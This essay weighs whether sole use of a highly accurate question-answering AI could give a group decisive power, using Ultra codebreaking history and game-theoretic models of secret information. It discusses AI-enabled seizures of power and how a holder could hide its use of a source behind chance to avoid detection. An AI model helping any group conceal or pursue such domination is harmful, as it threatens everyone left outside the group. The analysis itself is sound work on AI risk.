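# How much power superior intelligence has given its holders, and what that implies for exclusive access to a question-answering AI

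## The question and how decisive power can be measured

A question-answering AI affects the world only through the answers it gives. Suppose one government, company or circle of officials has one that answers almost any question correctly, and nobody else has anything like it. Its owners could ask where a rival keeps its submarines, which minister is about to resign, or how to build a better missile. Would they come to rule everyone else?

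Nobody has yet held quite that kind of advantage, but governments have held partial versions of it. They have read enemy ciphers, bought secrets and placed agents, and at times they have known far more than their rivals. The best-known case is Ultra, the Allied codename for intelligence from decrypted high-grade enemy ciphers in the Second World War. A cipher break and a question-answering AI both supply advisory intelligence, which is knowledge or advice that improves its holder's decisions but does nothing by itself. A decrypted order can help sink a ship only if somebody believes it and has an aircraft within range.

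### Question-answering AI and its operator

Researchers also call such a system an oracle AI. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) defined it as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. A machine more intelligent than people could steer the future toward flawed goals, and they studied confining it to answers as a way to limit the damage. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

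That argument concerns danger from the machine itself. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, added the danger from whoever controls it. He wrote that even an oracle that works exactly as its makers intended would be "a source of immense power" and could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage, his term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. He compared the oracle with a "genie", an AI that carries out a command and then waits for the next one. An operator can ask the oracle for the easiest way to do something, and it can return step-by-step instructions or even the source code for a genie. The two therefore hardly differ in ultimate capability. An oracle is somewhat slower and less convenient to use, but Bostrom thought that loss small compared with the gain in safety.

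*Superintelligence 15* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, pointed out that an AI that depends on human direction and consent could be very slow, depending on how much of its work people have to follow. A worse problem may be that people misread good advice, distrust it or lack the means to carry it out. An oracle and a genie would then do very different things for their owners, whatever they could do in principle. The history of codebreaking and espionage provides evidence about the size of that difference.

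The breadth of the answers also matters, because correct answers confer power only where they bear on something the holder is trying to do. Bostrom counted a pocket calculator as a very narrow oracle, and no one has taken power by using one. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a system that reliably reports whether a theorem has a proof in set theory. The entry identifies no way to use that ability to save the world, and it is equally hard to see how to use it to take over the world.

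### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient to achieve complete world domination. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on the fears that an American lead in AI might raise abroad, defines it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and also to sustain that position indefinitely.

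A group with such an advantage might not use it. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only nuclear power, and Bostrom thought it may have had a decisive military advantage, or been in a position to achieve one. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who favoured launching or threatening a first strike. The government instead proposed, in the Baruch plan of 1946, to put nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin refused, and the American monopoly ended in 1949. Bostrom's explanations for such restraint include aversion to risk, uncertainty about the outcome and cost. He also described a problem within any group that might seize power. If sixty members out of a hundred can disenfranchise the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty can do the same to the remaining twenty-five, and so on, so each member has a reason to keep the old rules. A small group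 with sole use of an AI would face the same problem.

It would also need its use of the AI to stay sole. Exclusive access is a period in which one person, group or state can use a capability that no rival can match, and Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* counts it among the main risk factors for a seizure of power with AI. A small game in Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, shows why exclusivity matters. A treasure lies in one of two places, with equal probability, and each of two players picks one place to search. If only one of them picks correctly, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0; otherwise each gets 1/2. Without advice both players average 1/2. Now let an AI tell one player where the treasure is. That player always searches the right place, while the rival guesses and is right half the time, so the informed player's average is

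½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾.

If the AI tells both players, each player's share returns to 1/2. A player with perfect private knowledge gets three times as much as the rival, who still gets a quarter of the treasure by luck. But this game is played only once, and in a longer contest the winner of one round might use the winnings to improve their odds in the next.

Past technological leads give some indication of how long exclusive access might last. Bostrom compared six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed, from the fission bomb to missiles with several independently aimed warheads, and found that the nearest follower trailed the leader by between one and 60 months. Ideas can also stay secret for years. British government cryptographers knew the main ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, and academics discovered them independently in 1976 and 1978.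 Bostrom argued that even a short lead could be decisive if AI progress accelerates. In his example, a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to a system that drives most of its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would reach strong superintelligence three months before its rival's system drives most of its own improvement.

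Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubted this in a guest passage in Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a technical lead still does research more slowly than the rest of the world unless the lead is enormous. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Its output would then be ten trillion dollars, which he noted would still be a modest fraction of the world's total. A reader objected that the team need not outproduce the world if it could control the right part of it, such as the armies. Christiano replied that theft and war are not obviously what AI is best at, and that a firm that grew rich through AI would more likely have its assets confiscated. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced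 AI might well overwhelm a rival state that has only today's systems, but give no decisive advantage over a rival one step behind. It adds that a country that saw itself falling behind might turn to sabotage or a military strike.

Christiano's calculation measures power by output, which is probably the wrong measure for advice. Knowledge of where a convoy will be tomorrow takes few resources to produce and may be worth many ships. But it is worth that much only to a side that already has a navy, so his doubt still applies in another form, because a small group with excellent answers would have only a small group's means of acting on them.

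### A scale of outcomes

Better knowledge might, at the extreme, let its holder dominate the world, but it can also bring smaller advantages. The examples below come mostly from the historian Harry Hinsley's *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1992).

1. **Lower costs.** The same side wins, but the holder loses less or the opponent loses more. In May 1941 the British had full details of the German plan to attack Crete, in good time. They lost the island anyway. In Hinsley's judgement the decrypts allowed them to make it a Pyrrhic victory for Germany.
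2. **A faster win.** The holder would have won in any case, only later. This is the most that knowledge can do where one side is already much stronger. At Alamein in October 1942 the British had about five times the enemy's strength in tanks and in the air, and Hinsley gave that superiority more weight than Ultra.
3. **A changed winner.** The holder wins a contest that it would otherwise have lost. Auchinleck, the British commander in the Middle East, believed that but for Ultra "Rommel would certainly have got through to Cairo" in the summer of 1942, and Hinsley agreed.
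4. **Lasting rule over others.** The holder gains control that its opponents cannot later undo. Readers of Grace's post proposed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated states of millions. Others answered that epidemics and large numbers of local allies did much of the work.

Decisive power, an advantage that changes who wins or who rules, begins at the third level. A decisive strategic advantage belongs at the top of the fourth level, since a group could gain lasting rule over one country without coming close to ruling the world.

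The level depends on the contest. If Ultra kept Rommel out of Cairo, it changed the winner of a campaign. It is much harder to tell whether it also changed the winner of the war, and an advantage that decides a battle may only shorten the war.

### Facts, forecasts and know-how

An adviser can supply facts about how things are, forecasts of what will happen, and know-how for building or achieving something. Codebreaking mostly supplied facts about an opponent. Before the Normandy landings of June 1944, the Allies used Ultra to help estimate the number, identity and location of the 58 German divisions in the west, and only two gaps in the estimate turned out to matter in the fighting. Decrypts sometimes revealed intentions as well, but these were also facts, because the opponent had already decided on them and written them down. In the spring of 1942, British codebreakers had a month's notice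 that Rommel meant to attack toward the end of May, but they learned nothing of his operational plans, and he won.

An AI could in principle supply all three kinds of answer, though probably not equally well. *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026), by the former US counterintelligence official Joel Brenner, argues that its limits are severe. An AI needs data to supply facts. In the weeks before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States flew no U-2 reconnaissance aircraft over Cuba for 38 days, and CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had placed no offensive missiles there, reasoning that it had never done such a thing before. Brenner thinks a system trained only on historical data would be inclined to make the same mistake. So the imaginary AI that answers almost any question correctly must either have very good access to what rivals hide or be able to infer it from what they leave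 in the open.

On forecasts, Brenner argues that the future is open and that politics feeds back on itself. Governments react to one another's moves, whereas carrying an umbrella does not change the weather. This seems right as an argument against certainty, but it is a weaker argument against an AI giving its holder an advantage. The holder only needs to foresee somewhat more than its rivals do, often enough for the difference to add up.

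Know-how may be the most important of the three, and the war record is a poor guide to it. From January 1941, decrypts confirmed the scale and timing of the German build-up against Greece. Hinsley thought they might have shown that no British force the Middle East could spare would stop the attack. More facts about the German army would not have helped the British, who needed more divisions or a way of fighting that made up for having too few. An AI with enough know-how might supply such a way of fighting. *Against racing to AGI* likewise names new kinds of weapons, along with much better strategic decisions, as possible sources of decisive advantage.

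Know-how is also easier to trust than a forecast. Bostrom observed that even an unreliable oracle is useful for questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as requests for mathematical proofs. A weapon design is harder to check than a proof, but engineers can build and test it. A forecast of an invasion next month can't be checked until then, so the leader who hears it can only ask how often earlier forecasts came true. However, know-how is hard to keep exclusive. Bostrom noted that laggards in the Cold War races often benefited from espionage, and that simply showing that an invention works encourages others to attempt it.

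### Counterfactuals

Placing a case on the scale requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the source, meaning the cipher break, agent or machine that supplied the knowledge. Historians of intelligence need counterfactuals more than most. Hinsley explained that Ultra stayed secret until the 1970s, so the standard histories of the war already described its effects without attributing them to it. Historians can learn from archives what a decrypt contained, when it arrived, what else the commander knew and which orders followed, but they have to estimate how the war would have gone without it. Hinsley called counterfactual history "a difficult exercise, not to say a dubious one", but held that nobody could grasp what Ultra was worth without it.

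His figures for the Atlantic illustrate the reasoning. In the four months to the end of June 1941, U-boats sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month. From July to December, when the British could read the German naval cipher and steer convoys away from the U-boats, the average was 120,000 tons a month. Over six months, the difference is a little under a million tons. But Germany had more U-boats at sea in the second half of the year, so without Ultra the sinkings would presumably have gone up. A calculation that allows for this puts the saving at about 1.5 million tons, or 350 ships. This still leaves open what Britain would have done, and failed to do, with 350 fewer ships.

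The estimate also depends on what the holder could have learned from other sources. At the battle of Mareth in Tunisia, in March 1943, Ultra decrypts gave full details of the enemy's strength and dispositions, but air reconnaissance and field intelligence were already providing adequate information, so losing Ultra would have changed little. Likewise, the fair comparison for an AI is with what its owners could have learned from their own experts and from any systems their rivals can also use.

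A counterfactual must also account for three limits on how much a source can help its holder. The first is uptake, the degree to which the holder believes, understands and acts on what the source supplies. Brenner's example of failed uptake is the Israeli intelligence chief who was certain in 1973, despite ample evidence, that Egypt would not cross the Suez Canal. The second is source protection, the steps a holder takes and the gains it gives up to keep an opponent from discovering the source. Wartime rules on Ultra delayed field commanders, and in July 1942 the authorities made a rare exception and let codebreakers in Cairo decrypt one valuable key on the spot. The third is adaptation, any change by opponents that reduces the advantage, whether or not they know where it comes from. Late in 1941, Germany responded to its shipping losses in the Mediterranean by sending aircraft and U-boats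 there, which neutralised Malta and made the shipping decrypts worthless while the British were still reading them.

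## What theory says better information is worth and what using it costs

Economists and game theorists have calculated what information is worth in contests far simpler than a war. Their models leave out most of what a historian would want to know, but they show which features of a contest make knowledge valuable and how much its holder gives up to keep a source secret.

### A decision maker without an opponent

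In the simplest case, a person must choose among actions whose results depend on an unknown fact, information about that fact is free, and nobody reacts to what the person does. More information then never makes the person worse off on average, because they can ignore it and choose as before. In the early 1950s the mathematician David Blackwell proved that one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision maker, whatever the decision, if and only if adding random errors to its reports could reproduce the other's reports. For many pairs of sources, neither can reproduce the other in this way, and the better one depends on the decision. For example, a spy who knows where an attack will fall is more useful than a decrypted message giving its date for some decisions and less useful for others.

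Blackwell's theorem ranks sources without giving the size of the benefit, which depends on what the holder can do with the report. Suppose a general must defend two points with one reserve, and the enemy is equally likely to attack either. Without information the reserve meets the attack half the time. With foreknowledge that is right 90% of the time, it meets the attack 90% of the time. Let *h* be the chance that a point holds if the reserve is there, and *g* the chance that it holds without the reserve. Foreknowledge then raises the chance of holding by

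(0.9 − 0.5) × (*h* − *g*).

If *h* is 0.8 and *g* is 0.2, the chance of holding rises from 50% to 74%. But if the reserve is too weak to make a difference, *h* equals *g* and the foreknowledge is worth nothing. It is also worth nothing to a general with two adequate reserves, who can put one at each point. It matters most to a side that has just enough force to win if it puts that force in the right place. The British in Greece in 1941, with good decrypts and too few divisions, were close to being too weak to benefit.

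A report is also worthless if it could not change the decision. Suppose the general already has good reason to put the chance of a northern attack at 95%. A source that is right 90% of the time then reports that the attack will come in the south. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a southern attack rises to only about 32%, so the reserve should stay in the north whatever the source reports. An AI that is right 90% of the time would add little on questions that experts already get right 95% of the time.

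All of this assumes the general knows how reliable the source is. If the general completely trusts a source that is right only 40% of the time, the reserve meets fewer attacks than it would if the general guessed.

### When opponents know that a player is informed

Information can lose all its value if the enemy learns that you have it and reacts. An attacker who knows that the general reads its orders can choose its target after sending them, or write false ones. A general who still trusts the decrypts could then do worse than by guessing. But in a contest where one side's gain is always the other's loss, the informed side can ignore its information and play as it would have without it, which guarantees it as much as before.

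This protection disappears when both sides can also gain from trading. Suppose a government is selling an oil concession worth either 0 or 100 to it, with equal probability, and always worth 20 more to the buyer. Suppose also that the price is always halfway between the lowest the seller would accept and the highest the buyer would pay.

- If neither side knows the value, the seller expects 50 and the buyer 70. They trade at 60, and each gains 10.
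- If the seller secretly knows the value, the buyer still offers 60. The seller accepts only when the concession is worthless, and so gains 60 half the time, an average of 30.
- If the buyer knows that the seller knows, the buyer won't pay 60. A seller with a valuable concession would want at least 100, which is more than the buyer would pay without being able to tell the two cases apart. They trade only when the concession is worthless, at a price of 10, and the seller gains an average of 5.

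Secret knowledge triples the seller's gain, but halves it if the buyer knows the seller has that knowledge. The seller would like to promise not to use what it knows, but the buyer has no reason to believe the promise. A company or state with sole use of a very accurate AI could face the same problem in any negotiation, since the other side would see its willingness to sign as a warning.

Fear can do more damage than lost trade. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined how a small initial chance of attack might grow as each side fears what the other fears. Learning where a rival keeps its missiles could start this process. The rival would have reason to fear a first strike and might strike early, which the informed side would then have to fear. This particular fear does not arise if the informed side keeps its knowledge secret.

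### Choosing when to use a secret

A holder can keep its knowledge hidden by never acting on it, but then the knowledge is useless. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), the political scientist Robert Axelrod noted that cracked codes, spies, double agents and new weapons all make surprise possible, but the holder usually has to risk revealing them to achieve it. The holder must decide whether to take that risk now or keep the resource for a later event that may matter more.

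In Axelrod's answer, the holder lets low-stakes events pass and acts only when the stakes reach a threshold. He illustrated this with a dice game in which the player pays to stay in while waiting for a good roll. A player who acts on any roll makes $7 on average. Waiting for a three or better raises the average to $8.25, the highest possible, but waiting for a six loses $3 on average.

An extreme case shows how much the threshold can cost. Suppose that a holder can use a source only once. In each period the stakes are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the holder gives the next period 0.9 times the weight of the present one. Let *V* be the value of having the source at the start of a period, before the stakes are known. Waiting is worth 0.9*V*, so the holder should act whenever the stakes exceed *t* = 0.9*V*. With probability *t* the holder waits, which is worth *t*. Otherwise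 it acts, at stakes that average (1 + *t*)/2. Therefore

*V* = *t* × *t* + (1 − *t*) × (1 + *t*)/2 = (1 + *t*²)/2.

Combining the two equations gives *t* ≈ 0.63 and *V* ≈ 0.70. The holder leaves the source unused in 63% of the periods in which they still have it. This is better than using it at once, which would earn 0.5 on average. But if use never exposed the source, the holder would earn an average of 0.5 in every period, for a total value of 5. The need for secrecy therefore removes about six-sevenths of the knowledge's potential value. For a more patient holder, with a weight of 0.99, the threshold rises to 0.87, and the holder would act in only about one period in eight.

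Axelrod concluded that leaders may become overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes get large, because a series of small crises reveals little about an opponent who is saving a secret for a big one. By the same reasoning, outsiders who watched a group with exclusive access to an AI might see nothing unusual for years. Axelrod also observed that the long gaps between important events in peacetime can favour earlier use. If a source runs the same risk of discovery each year, it is less likely to survive until the next important event in peacetime than in war. The holder then has a reason to use it for peacetime aims, such as influencing what a rival invests in defence. Negotiators can sometimes remove the temptation to betray a treaty by dividing its implementation into stages with similar stakes, so that no single stage is important enough to make betrayal worthwhile.

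Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, extended the model to resources that may survive being used. They had in mind ways of breaking into a rival's computers, many of which depend on zero-day exploits, meaning methods that take advantage of software flaws nobody has yet reported. They described a resource by two probabilities. *Stealth*, *S*, is the chance that it will still work in the next period if the holder uses it now. *Persistence*, *P*, is the chance that it will still work if the holder leaves it alone. If the holder acts whenever the stakes reach a threshold *T*, *q* is the chance that they do so in a given period, *G* is the average gain from acting, and *w* is the weight on the next period, then the value of the resource is

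*V* = *qG* / [(1 − *wP*) + *qw*(*P* − *S*)].

Greater stealth and greater persistence both raise this value, but stealth favors using the resource sooner, while persistence favors waiting for higher stakes. Axelrod and Iliev let the stakes be the roll of a die and set *w* at 0.9. With persistence at 0.8 and stealth at only 0.1, the best rule is to wait for a three or higher, and the resource is worth 4.29. When stealth rises to 0.8, equal to persistence, use adds no risk, so the holder should act on every roll, and the value almost triples to 12.50. When they set stealth at half of persistence, the holder should use a resource with persistence of 0.1 on any roll, but save one with persistence of 1 for a four or higher.

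The best time to use a resource also depends on how much the stakes vary. In international affairs a few events are far more important than the rest, which the model represents by changing the die's payoffs from 1 through 6 to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With persistence at 0.8 and stealth at 0.1, it is then best to act only on a roll of five or six. Someone whose stakes hardly vary, such as a thief selling stolen credit card numbers, should use the resource as soon as possible and for as long as possible.

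Axelrod and Iliev compared these rules with real decisions. Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, relied on four zero-day exploits at once. Fixing any one of them might have stopped the worm, so its persistence was probably low. Its designers also made it hard to notice, and it avoided detection for 17 months. Low persistence, high stealth and high stakes all favoured immediate use, and Stuxnet was apparently used immediately. By contrast, Axelrod and Iliev judged that China used its control of rare-earth metals too early, because that resource was highly persistent and very conspicuous. In 2010 China supplied 97% of the world's exports, and importers were content to let their own production close. Then Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing trawler, and China cut off the supply. Japan released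 the captain within three days, and importing countries began investing in production elsewhere.

These cases illustrate the model more than they test it. High stakes, high stealth and low persistence can each explain early use, and Axelrod and Iliev judged all three after the event. In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin similarly objected that the stakes are too poorly defined to be useful, since every situation seems to have high stakes in a polarised political setting. They added that tomorrow's stakes depend on today's, and that the model leaves out losses that follow discovery, such as the diplomatic harm to the United States after Germany learned that Angela Merkel's phone had been tapped. Axelrod and Iliev did write that an attacker should count such losses when estimating its gain. The objection about tomorrow's stakes is more serious, and Axelrod had shown in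 1979 that a simple threshold need not be the best rule in a wider class of models.

Paulson and Griffin's alternative subtracts expected losses from expected gains in every period after a weapon's release. If gains and losses stay constant or shrink at a steady rate, the attacker should release the weapon immediately or never. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because an attacker has no reason to wait unless the stakes might rise later.

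Persistence is probably the more useful idea for thinking about exclusive access to an AI. Axelrod and Iliev argued that a growing market for zero-day exploits lowers the persistence of each one, because someone else is more likely to find the same flaw and sell it to the target. Holders should then use their exploits sooner and for lower stakes. Competing AI developers would have the same effect on a leader's exclusive access. A group that expected rivals to match its system within months would have little reason to save it for a great crisis, even if heavy use revealed it.

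### Actions that reveal what a player knows

Axelrod's models treat the opponent's reaction as a fixed probability. In the 1960s the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied an opponent who watches the informed side's moves and draws the best possible conclusions from them. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) surveys the theory, and one of the applications it lists is a conflict in which one side may understand the other's communications.

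At the start, a fair coin flip sets the state to A or B. Only the informed side learns which, and the opponent knows this. The two sides then play the same game repeatedly. In each round, the informed side picks a row, top or bottom, and the opponent picks a column, left or right. Both see the moves but not the payoffs, and whatever one gains the other loses. Both care about their average result over a very long time.

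Suppose two sides play a repeated game that is in either state A or state B, and only one side knows which. The informed side picks the row and its opponent picks the column. The informed side wins 1 at top-left in state A or at bottom-right in state B, and 0 otherwise. Its obvious strategy is to play top in A and bottom in B. In the first round the opponent can only guess the column, so the informed side wins 1/2 on average. But its move reveals the state. If it played top, the opponent plays right from then on, and the informed side wins 0 in every later round.

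The informed side could instead ignore what it knows and choose its row by tossing a coin, so that its moves reveal nothing. Whatever column the opponent chooses, the payoff is 1 only when the state and the row both match that column. This happens a quarter of the time, so the informed side earns 1/4 per round on average. After two rounds the two strategies have earned the same total, and after that ignoring the information is better. Aumann and Maschler's theory shows that no strategy earns more than 1/4 per round in the long run. The side would have earned the same 1/4 had it known nothing, so in this game perfect knowledge is worth nothing over a long enough contest. Against an unsuspecting opponent who kept choosing columns at random, it would have earned 1/2 per round by using its knowledge.

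If the payoffs are negative instead, the informed side loses 1 at top-left in A and at bottom-right in B. It loses 1/4 per round if it ignores its knowledge, but nothing if it uses that knowledge fully, playing bottom in A and top in B. The opponent still works out the state after one round, but can't exploit this because the informed side's chosen row is safe in both columns.

The two games differ in what the opponent can do after learning the truth. Aumann and Maschler expressed this difference with a function *u*(*p*), which gives the value of the game if both sides know only that state A has probability *p*. In the game of prizes, *u*(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest, at 1/4, when the opponent is most uncertain and falls to 0 when the opponent is sure. In the game of losses, *u*(*p*) = −*p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest when the opponent is most uncertain and rises to 0 when the opponent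 is sure. The informed side chooses how closely its moves follow the truth, and this lets it split the opponent's belief into any set of new beliefs that average to the old one. It gains from doing so only if the average of *u* at the new beliefs is higher than *u* at the old one. The long-run value is therefore the smallest concave function that lies on or above *u*, roughly the curve of *u* with its dips bridged by straight lines.

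Sometimes the best course is to use the information only in part. Renault's example gives the opponent three columns:

| State and row | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| B, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| B, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the informed side reveals the state, the opponent picks the middle column in A and the left one in B, and pays nothing. If the informed side reveals nothing, the opponent picks the right column, where the payments in the two states cancel out on average. The informed side does best by choosing a row at random at the start and playing it in every round. In state A it chooses top with probability 3/4 and bottom with probability 1/4, and in state B it reverses these odds. An opponent who sees top thinks A is 75% likely and expects to pay an average of at least 1 per round, whichever column it picks. The informed side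 earns 1 per round because it acts against its own knowledge a quarter of the time, which keeps the opponent from being certain of the state.

Two of this theory's assumptions lower the value of information. The first is that the contest is very long. In a shorter one, knowledge can earn something extra before the opponent catches up. This extra gain per round is at most a constant divided by the square root of the number of rounds, so it may fade slowly. The theory also assumes that the state never changes. A codebreaker who reads new orders every day is better off, because acting on Monday's order reveals nothing about Tuesday's, though it may lead the enemy to suspect the source. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) relaxed a different assumption, that players care about their long-run average payoff. They allowed payoffs that depend in other ways on long-run play, and found that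 the informed side can guarantee the same amount as before. In one of their examples, however, the game has no value, which means that the opponent cannot hold the informed side to that amount.

Facts about an opponent's plans resemble the game of prizes, since an opponent who discovers the leak can change the plans. Much know-how is closer to the game of losses, because a state that learns how to build a cheaper power station or a better vaccine benefits even if everyone can see that it knows. Military know-how falls in between, because rivals who see a new weapon can copy it or develop a defence. A question-answering AI that supplied mostly know-how would therefore lose less of its value through open use than a cipher break does.

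### Hiding the source behind chance

Opponents in Aumann and Maschler's games see every move exactly. In war, opponents usually see only the results of moves, which also depend on weather, mechanical failures and luck. In *Enigma*, Oehlen (2025) models this uncertainty to study how the Allies used decrypts in the Battle of the Atlantic.

Germany knows only the probability that the Allies can read its messages. In the first of two periods, the Allies choose how many ships to try to save, or how many U-boats to try to sink. Each additional one takes more effort than the last, and reading the messages reduces the effort for all of them. Germany sees the result, which chance has raised or lowered, and decides whether to pay for a more secure cipher. If it does, the Allies lose their advantage in the second period.

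Germany's best rule is to upgrade only if the result is too good to be luck. Write *L* for the number of ships the Allies would aim to save if they could not read the messages, *H* for the number they would aim at if they could and had no future to think about, and *φ* for the width of the range over which chance can move the result. A result above *L* + *φ*/2 proves that the Allies are reading the messages. Allies who can do so should then aim at

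*H* × [1 − *β*(*H* − *L*)/(2*φ*)],

where *β* is the weight they give to the second period.

Suppose *L* is 10, *H* is 20, chance adds or subtracts up to 10 ships (so *φ* is 20), and both periods count equally. Germany upgrades if more than 20 ships escape, which happens half the time if the Allies aim at 20. Under the formula, the Allies should aim at 15, which cuts the chance of an upgrade to one in four. They give up a quarter of the ships they could have saved in the first period, but those ships take the most effort to save, so the net benefit in that period falls by only about 6%. Over both periods, the source keeps about 80% of the value it would have had if Germany could never detect it. In the one-use example above, the holder kept about a seventh. How much value is lost to secrecy thus depends heavily on whether an opponent can tell the effects of the source from ordinary luck.

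Oehlen derived three predictions from the formula, which he then tested on decrypted U-boat messages.

1. **Restraint falls as noise rises.** If chance can move the result by 20 ships in either direction instead of 10, the Allies in the example should aim at 17.5. Germany knew exactly how many U-boats it had but much less about Allied merchant shipping. The Allies should therefore have used decrypts more freely to steer convoys away from danger than to sink U-boats.
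2. **Restraint falls as the end nears.** When little of the contest remains, there is less future advantage to protect. Halving the weight on the second period also raises the target to 17.5.
3. **Restraint rises with the value of keeping the source.** Oehlen reasoned that lost shipping threatened Britain more than the United States, so British forces should have been more cautious with decrypts than American ones.

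The prediction about noise suggests that an AI's owner could profit quietly for a long time in settings where outcomes have many causes, such as financial markets or scientific research. A bid for lasting rule over others would be much harder to pass off as luck. The prediction about timing implies that a group making such a bid would have almost no reason for restraint once it expected its next move to settle the contest, so opponents could not infer from its earlier caution that it would stay cautious.

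States have another reason for moderation in peacetime, because governments often tolerate some spying. *Spies in a Barrel* (bin Oslan and Johnson, 2024) models foreign agents who limit what they do to lower the chance of discovery, and a host state that intervenes only when espionage exceeds a level both sides tacitly accept. That level depends partly on the value of good relations in the future. A state that used an AI to learn its neighbours' secrets might therefore hold back even after they suspected it, as long as they had not yet decided to respond.

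Oehlen's model also assumes that the opponent has an effective remedy, because a new cipher puts the Allies back where they would have been without the source. Rivals who discovered that one group had a superior question-answering AI could guard their data better and change their plans, but the group would still have the AI. To remove the advantage, they would have to build a comparable system, steal the existing one, or stop the group from using it.

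## Statistical studies of what secret information changed

Oehlen's model predicts that the holder of a secret source will hold back most where the enemy can best judge the results. Predictions like this are hard to test because governments keep intelligence records closed for decades. Governments also look hardest for information when they are in most danger, so a simple comparison could make good intelligence look like a cause of defeat. A few economists have found archives and chance historical events that allow better comparisons.

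### Codebreaking speed and shipping losses

Oehlen collected the 43,272 decrypted U-boat messages from December 1942 to May 1945 that are held in the British National Archives. He used machine learning to read the scans, and matched the messages to the 676 U-boats that went on patrol in those months. In a sample of 100 messages that he checked by hand, the program found 42 of the 47 position reports and produced no false ones. About 30% of the decrypts contained a position, typically to within a square 11 kilometres across. The Allies learned a given U-boat's position on about one patrol day in ten.

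How soon the codebreakers read a message could matter a great deal. On the morning of 12 October 1941, Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, told naval intelligence in London that four U-boats threatened convoy SC48, which was sailing from Nova Scotia to Liverpool. By 1:15 that afternoon the convoy had new orders, and it avoided the U-boats. Three days later it met another U-boat by chance and lost three ships; the codebreakers had read that U-boat's instructions 26 hours too late.

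Bletchley Park moved effort and machines to the keys that mattered most, so it may have worked fastest on the most dangerous days. Because this could distort a comparison of days with fast and slow codebreaking, Oehlen compared odd and even calendar days instead. The German navy changed the outer settings of its Enigma cipher machines every day but the inner settings only on odd days, so on even days the codebreakers could reuse part of the previous day's work. From November 1943 to May 1945, they broke even-day keys about 8 hours sooner than odd-day keys, when the average key took 30 hours. Over all the periods in which the Allies were reading the cipher, U-boats hit 23% fewer merchant ships on even days, a difference of about 0.17 ships a day.

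Few other causes would follow a two-day cycle, but the evidence is still weak. U-boats also hit fewer ships on even days, by 0.12 a day, in periods when the Allies could not read the cipher. Losses were much heavier in those periods, so the difference is only 6% and could easily be chance, but it is not clearly smaller than 0.17. The timing also weakens the case. The average key took more than a day to break, so part of the benefit of an even-day key should have come on the following odd day. Oehlen calls the result suggestive, and he found no similar cycle in U-boat losses.

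### U-boats that gave away their positions

Oehlen's main design compares each U-boat whose position a decrypt revealed on a given day with others on patrol whose positions the Allies had not learned that day or in the previous five days. If the two groups would otherwise have fared alike, any later difference between them measures the effect of the decrypt.

U-boats in his sample sank 0.89 merchant ships per hundred days on patrol. After a decrypt revealed a U-boat's position, its rate fell by 0.72, or about 80%, and stayed down for at least five days. Before the decrypt, the two groups' sinking rates had shown no sign of diverging. Large ships, small ships and ships sailing without cargo all benefited to a similar degree, as expected if the Allies steered every ship they could away from a U-boat whose position they knew.

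The danger to the U-boats themselves rose much less. A U-boat whose position the Allies had decrypted was 1.1 percentage points less likely to survive the next five days, which amounts to one extra sinking for every 90 position reports. This figure can't be compared directly with the 80%, which is on a different scale. Nearly 4% of the U-boats in the comparison sank within five days anyway, so a decrypted position raised the risk by about 30%.

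Decrypts that gave no position had no lasting effect on either outcome. The Allies could also locate a transmitting U-boat roughly from its radio signal, without decrypting the message. If direction-finding had caused most of the effect seen with decrypts that did give positions, messages without positions should have hurt U-boats as well.

But U-boats did not report their positions at random. A commander might report because he had sighted a convoy, and then lose his U-boat in the fight that followed. Oehlen left out messages that mentioned convoys, and the results barely changed. U-boats that reported were also further west than the rest, and when he adjusted for location, experience and past success, the fall in sinkings shrank to between 0.55 and 0.68 per hundred days. A commander might also report because he was short of fuel or torpedoes and going home, in which case he would sink fewer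 ships whether or not anybody read the message. Oehlen adjusted for the length of the patrol but not for fuel or torpedoes, so U-boats going home may explain some of the 80%.

A few commanders may have sensed the danger. The more successful half reported their positions on about 4% of days early in their careers and about 3% after 300 days on patrol. The less successful half showed no such decline. The trend is weak enough that it could be due to chance.

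### Restraint or lack of means

The Allies sank few of the U-boats they had located. Oehlen argues that they often chose not to attack, so as to protect the source.

If the Allies were rationing their attacks, we would expect them to have targeted the most dangerous U-boats. Oehlen ranked U-boat commanders by their success against merchant ships. A decrypted position lowered a U-boat's chance of surviving five days by 1.9 percentage points if its commander was in the top half, and hardly at all otherwise. As Oehlen's model predicts, the effect on survival was also larger in 1944 and 1945 than earlier in the war, and larger in American waters than in British ones, where it was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

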